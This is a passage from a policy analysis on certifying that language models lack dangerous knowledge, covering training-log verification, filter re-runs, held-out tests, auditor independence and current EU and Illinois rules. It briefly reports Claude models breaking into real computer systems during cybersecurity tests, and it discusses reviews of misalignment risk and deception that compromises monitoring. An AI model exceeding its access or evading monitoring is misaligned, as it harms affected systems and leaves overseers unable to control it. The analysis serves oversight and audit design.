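With secure hardware, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel's protected areas used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could have signed false attestations. A large training run may also use thousands of processors, all of which would need to support the feature. Cryptographic proofs don't rely on a chip maker, but producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation, which probably rules them out for training large language models at present.

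### Repeating part of the training

An outsider could instead repeat randomly selected steps from a committed log. Repeating 300 of 100,000 steps would take about 0.3% of the original training's computing, plus the work of setting up the system.

Whether checking 300 steps is enough depends on how many entries are false. By the rule of three, 300 clean checks can rule out more than about 1,000 false entries, but not fewer, and this assumes that every false entry fails when its step is repeated. If a developer secretly used a photograph in ten steps and falsified those entries, the 300 checks would have only about a 3% chance of finding any of them.

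Partial repetition is therefore much better at checking the removal of a whole subject. The strictest filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study removed about 8% of the training documents. If a developer had secretly left them in, a batch of 1,000 random documents would have contained about 80 of them, so almost every entry in the log would have to be false. Even a few checks would probably expose crude falsification. Good substitutes could still pass, but the developer would have to find them for nearly all 100,000 steps instead of ten.

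The outsider needs the checkpoints, the training program and the data for the selected steps. Developers regard much of this as a trade secret, and the data may include personal information. Doing the checks on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of a leak, but the outsider would then have to trust the developer's machines.

A perfect log is also useless if it describes a different model from the one the developer releases. The developer might run a second, unrecorded training session, or train the logged model further on the excluded documents. If the model is open-weight, anyone can calculate the fingerprint of its parameters and compare it with the log's last entry. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the auditor needs access to the servers or an attestation from them, and has to repeat the check whenever the developer updates the model.

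## What should a certificate of knowledge removal rest on?

A certificate about dangerous knowledge should rest mainly on tests of the released model, because even accurate records may describe a different model from the one people use. The certifier should choose those tests and use the developer's records to decide where to look. If a person wants assurance that a developer no longer uses a particular photograph, the certificate has to rest mainly on the records because, as Thudi and colleagues argued, examining the finished model cannot establish this.

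### One requirement for each kind of failure

To guard against false records, the certifier needs the raw records, preferably from someone other than the developer. A data supplier can confirm which collections it sold, much as NuSil could have told TÜV how much gel it had delivered to PIP. A cloud company can confirm how much computing the developer rented. A bill for twice the logged amount would suggest an unrecorded training run, though it wouldn't show what the developer trained on. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of tracking *compute accounting*. They acknowledge that it is technically difficult and that auditors will often have to trust a company's figures.

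Where only the developer has the records, the certifier should get all of them and search them itself, because even a developer with every reason to search well can miss something. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts that year for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

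A certifier can detect skipped steps by repeating them. It could pick random portions of the unfiltered data, run the developer's filter on its own machine and compare the output with what went into training. If engineers had forgotten to filter the scientific papers, the output would not match the training data. The certifier should keep secret which portions it will check, since the developer could otherwise clean up just those. This secrecy matters more than an unannounced visit, because a visitor to a data centre would see nothing equivalent to PIP's containers of industrial silicone.

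Only tests of the finished model can reveal that a process was ineffective. The developer should not see the questions in advance or watch the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the testing.

The certifier's own tests can also be faulty. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for errors in their own software for checking AI safety benchmarks. For one model, the software could extract only 44% of the answers from the text and counted the rest as wrong. In a test of knowledge removal, the same error would make a knowledgeable model look ignorant. The researchers introduced another error while repairing the software. This was a small case study, so it does not show how common such errors are. A simple safeguard is to give the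 same test to a model known to have the knowledge, because if that model also fails, the test is probably broken.

### Who pays, and who can report a problem

In Gujarat, false passes became much rarer when auditors were randomly assigned, a central fund paid them, and other staff repeated some of their measurements. An AI regulator could copy this by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a levy on developers. Random assignment would achieve less if only two or three organisations understood both language models and dangerous biology. In that case, having a second team repeat some of the tests might matter more. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors. For the top two of their four audit levels, they would also require stricter independence, including payment from a source other than the audited company.

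Staff need a protected way to contact the certifier directly. A Ranbaxy insider told the FDA where to look, and a tip-off helped expose PIP, but Boeing employees' concerns about MCAS never reached the FAA. An internal hotline might not have changed that. An engineer who reports an unfiltered backup of the training data could save a certifier months of searching.

### A hypothetical file

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight language model and says the model lacks knowledge of how to make respiratory viruses more dangerous. The developer filtered the training data, and it lets the certifier compare the model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The results in this example are invented.

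| The developer's document | What could be wrong | The certifier's own check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the subject | It may be too narrow. | Virologists write a definition before reading the developer's. | They add one topic, and the certifier tests the wider subject. |
| Filter code and log of removed documents | Staff may have skipped data, or the filter may miss documents. | Run the filter again on random portions of the data, with 300 known examples mixed in. | The output matches the training data, but the filter catches only 270 of the 300 examples. |
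| Score on a public benchmark | The developer may have prepared the model for the benchmark. | Ask 400 unpublished questions, each with four possible answers. | The model scores 27%, and the unfiltered model 61%. |
| Statement that the model has no hidden knowledge | The model may hold it in recoverable form. | Retrain the model on some of the questions and ask the others. | The model scores 29%, and the unfiltered model 62%. |
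| Statement that the tested model is the released one | The developer may have changed it. | Compare fingerprints of the parameters. | They match. |

The filter caught 90% of the planted examples. If the log lists 200,000 removed documents, all of them on the subject, the original data contained about 222,000 such documents (200,000/0.9), and about 22,000 remained. This assumes that the planted examples were as hard to recognise as the real documents. Reading documents at random would have been a poor substitute for planting examples. In a training set of 500 million documents, a certifier who read 3,000 would have only about a 12% chance of finding any of the 22,000.

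A score of 27% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it does not prove that the model knows nothing. With 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22.6% to 31.4%. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score on average

k + 0.25(1 − k).

Setting this equal to 31.4% gives k ≈ 8.5%, so the model could plausibly retain about one answer in twelve. If one of those answers is the step that a would-be attacker cannot work out, the model could still supply it despite the low average.

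The relearning test follows Deeb and Roger's method, repeated five times, each time with a fresh copy of the model, so that every question is held out once. The increase from 27% to 29% could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no sign of hidden knowledge.

The certifier should also measure how easily someone could teach the model the missing subject. Suppose that, with $400 of computing, someone could train the model on published papers until it matched the unfiltered model's score. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would want to know that, even though it would not mean the removal had failed.

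The certifier could then sign this sentence:

> We tested the released model with this fingerprint on our 400 unpublished questions about the defined subject. It scored 27%, and 29% after retraining on related questions, while guessing scores 25%. Retraining on published papers restored the missing knowledge at a cost of about $400.

The certifier could not sign "the knowledge has been removed" or "the model is safe". Directly below the statement it does sign, it should list what it did not check, which here would include questions in other languages, manipulative prompts, compressed versions of the model, use of the model with web search, and the developer's other models. It should also disclose the estimate of 22,000 remaining documents.

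A certificate for a model on the developer's own servers would also need to state when it lapses. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a model stays the same but the system around it changes. If the developer added web search after the tests, the results might no longer describe what users can get from the model.

### What current rules require

The EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and policing. For most of the uses the Act lists, the developer follows the internal-control route and checks its own quality system and technical documentation. The other route, mainly for biometric systems such as face recognition, involves an outside assessor called a notified body. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes notified bodies evaluating high-risk systems through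 external audits, which overstates how often the Act requires an outside assessor.

The notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, as TÜV did at PIP. It has to run its own tests if the developer's tests do not satisfy it, and it can ask for access to the trained model once other reasonable means have failed. But a notified body that finds the paperwork convincing may never do either.

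The duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Neither route would normally cover a general-purpose language model whose developer says the model lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses. Article 55 of the Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Li and colleagues, the article calls for documented evaluations but does not prescribe a particular academic benchmark.

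Companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like ISO 9001, it covers an organisation's management system, including whether the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The standard isn't meant to certify models, so a company could hold a valid certificate and sell a model that still contains the knowledge it had meant to remove. A customer might easily misunderstand the certificate, as patients misunderstood the CE mark on PIP's implants.

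In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, developers of the models that require the most computing power will need an audit every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

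The audit mainly concerns process. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer writes a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including by following the framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model. If a developer promised in its framework to filter out papers on pathogens, the auditor could find that it had done so without learning whether the filtering worked.

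The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. That would make it hard to search for patterns like those that exposed Synapse's copied blood curves.

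Protection for staff starts earlier, in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act's own protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only filters data might not qualify. However, the act also amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

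### Levels of assurance

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues goes further than any of these rules. Its four levels differ in how much the auditor can examine and what the company could still hide.

| Level | Duration | Examples of the auditor's work | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Run private tests through the system's ordinary interface | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
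| 2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's tests and confirm which model customers use | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Examine any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Verify hardware and make unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

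The cost estimates are very uncertain and cover whole audits, which address many risks besides dangerous knowledge. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first level could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The hypothetical file needs roughly the second level of access, because the certifier examines training data and confirms the model's identity. An auditor with that access could miss an undisclosed training run, but this matters less for an open-weight model, since the certifier tests the released parameters, whatever training produced them.

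METR has already done reviews of this general kind by agreement with a company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

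The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This raises a concern about the Illinois law, under which the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report.

Jurkovic and colleagues set a good example by stating their review's limits at the start. They called it "relatively lightweight", explained what it was based on, and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but had made no redactions.

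Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions.

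### The case for relying on the process

Checking the process is usually cheaper than testing the model. A developer that filters its data already has the code and the log, and one inspection can cover every model trained on the same data. A certifier who relies on tests has to repeat them for each model. Good questions on dangerous subjects are also expensive to write, as the $200,000 cost of the WMDP datasets and tests suggests.

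Testing also creates dangers. A list of 400 hard questions about making viruses more dangerous, with correct answers, could help an attacker if it leaked. To measure how easily someone could restore the knowledge, the certifier has to build the model that the developer tried to avoid building. It can test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP-Bio, but then it has to assume that a model ignorant of the stand-ins is also ignorant of the dangerous knowledge. Limiting the work to a few certifiers who use isolated machines and delete the retrained copies would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

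Developers also worry about their secrets. A certifier who reads a filtering log on the company's premises can leak less than one who takes away a copy of an unreleased model. But the log and the training data are often trade secrets too, and a certifier can query a model through its ordinary interface without seeing either. If the model is open-weight, its parameters are already public.

The main argument for testing the model is that the certifier does not have to guess in advance what went wrong. A certifier who checked only which genomes Evo 2's developers had excluded would have had no reason to object to the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that AI needs audits of both the final product and its development.

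A regulator with a limited budget could inspect the process at every large developer and test only some of the models, chosen partly by risk and partly at random. That would be reasonable for models with modest abilities. But for an open-weight model that might help someone make a weapon if the removal failed, the cost of testing seems small compared with the harm from wrongly certifying it.

### Where the comparison with aircraft, accounts and drugs breaks down

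Some of the reasons for certifying a process apply much less to AI models. An inspector who dissolves a tablet destroys it, and the next tablet may differ. A certifier can copy a model exactly and retrain the copy without affecting the original. A result for one copy holds for every identical copy. The certifier can also ask the model thousands of questions at once, at little cost. Testing should therefore play a larger part in certifying models than in certifying drugs.

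In other respects, certifying knowledge removal is harder, because people can disagree about what knowledge a model must lack, whereas Wirecard's bank balance had a definite value. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a similar dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others, while its developer used the same data to reply that it met a different definition of fairness.

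The Illinois law, for example, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information a model provides that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere. Much of what a developer would filter comes from published papers, so a model that repeated those papers might pose no catastrophic risk under the law. A regulator might still see a catastrophic risk if the model could gather scattered findings and explain them to a novice.

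There is also no agreed standard for how much removal is enough. A generic drug has to fall within a set range of the original, but nobody has established what score or retraining cost should count as removal. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the broader objection that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. She was writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Her objection has less force against the much narrower claim that a model cannot answer questions on a defined subject, though it applies fully to a promise that a model is "safe".

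Aircraft certifiers can also learn from their mistakes in ways AI certifiers may not. Investigators recovered the MAX's flight data and worked out what MCAS had done, but if a model helped someone make a weapon, investigators might never discover its role. Regulators also grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so the certifier has to find the error before release.
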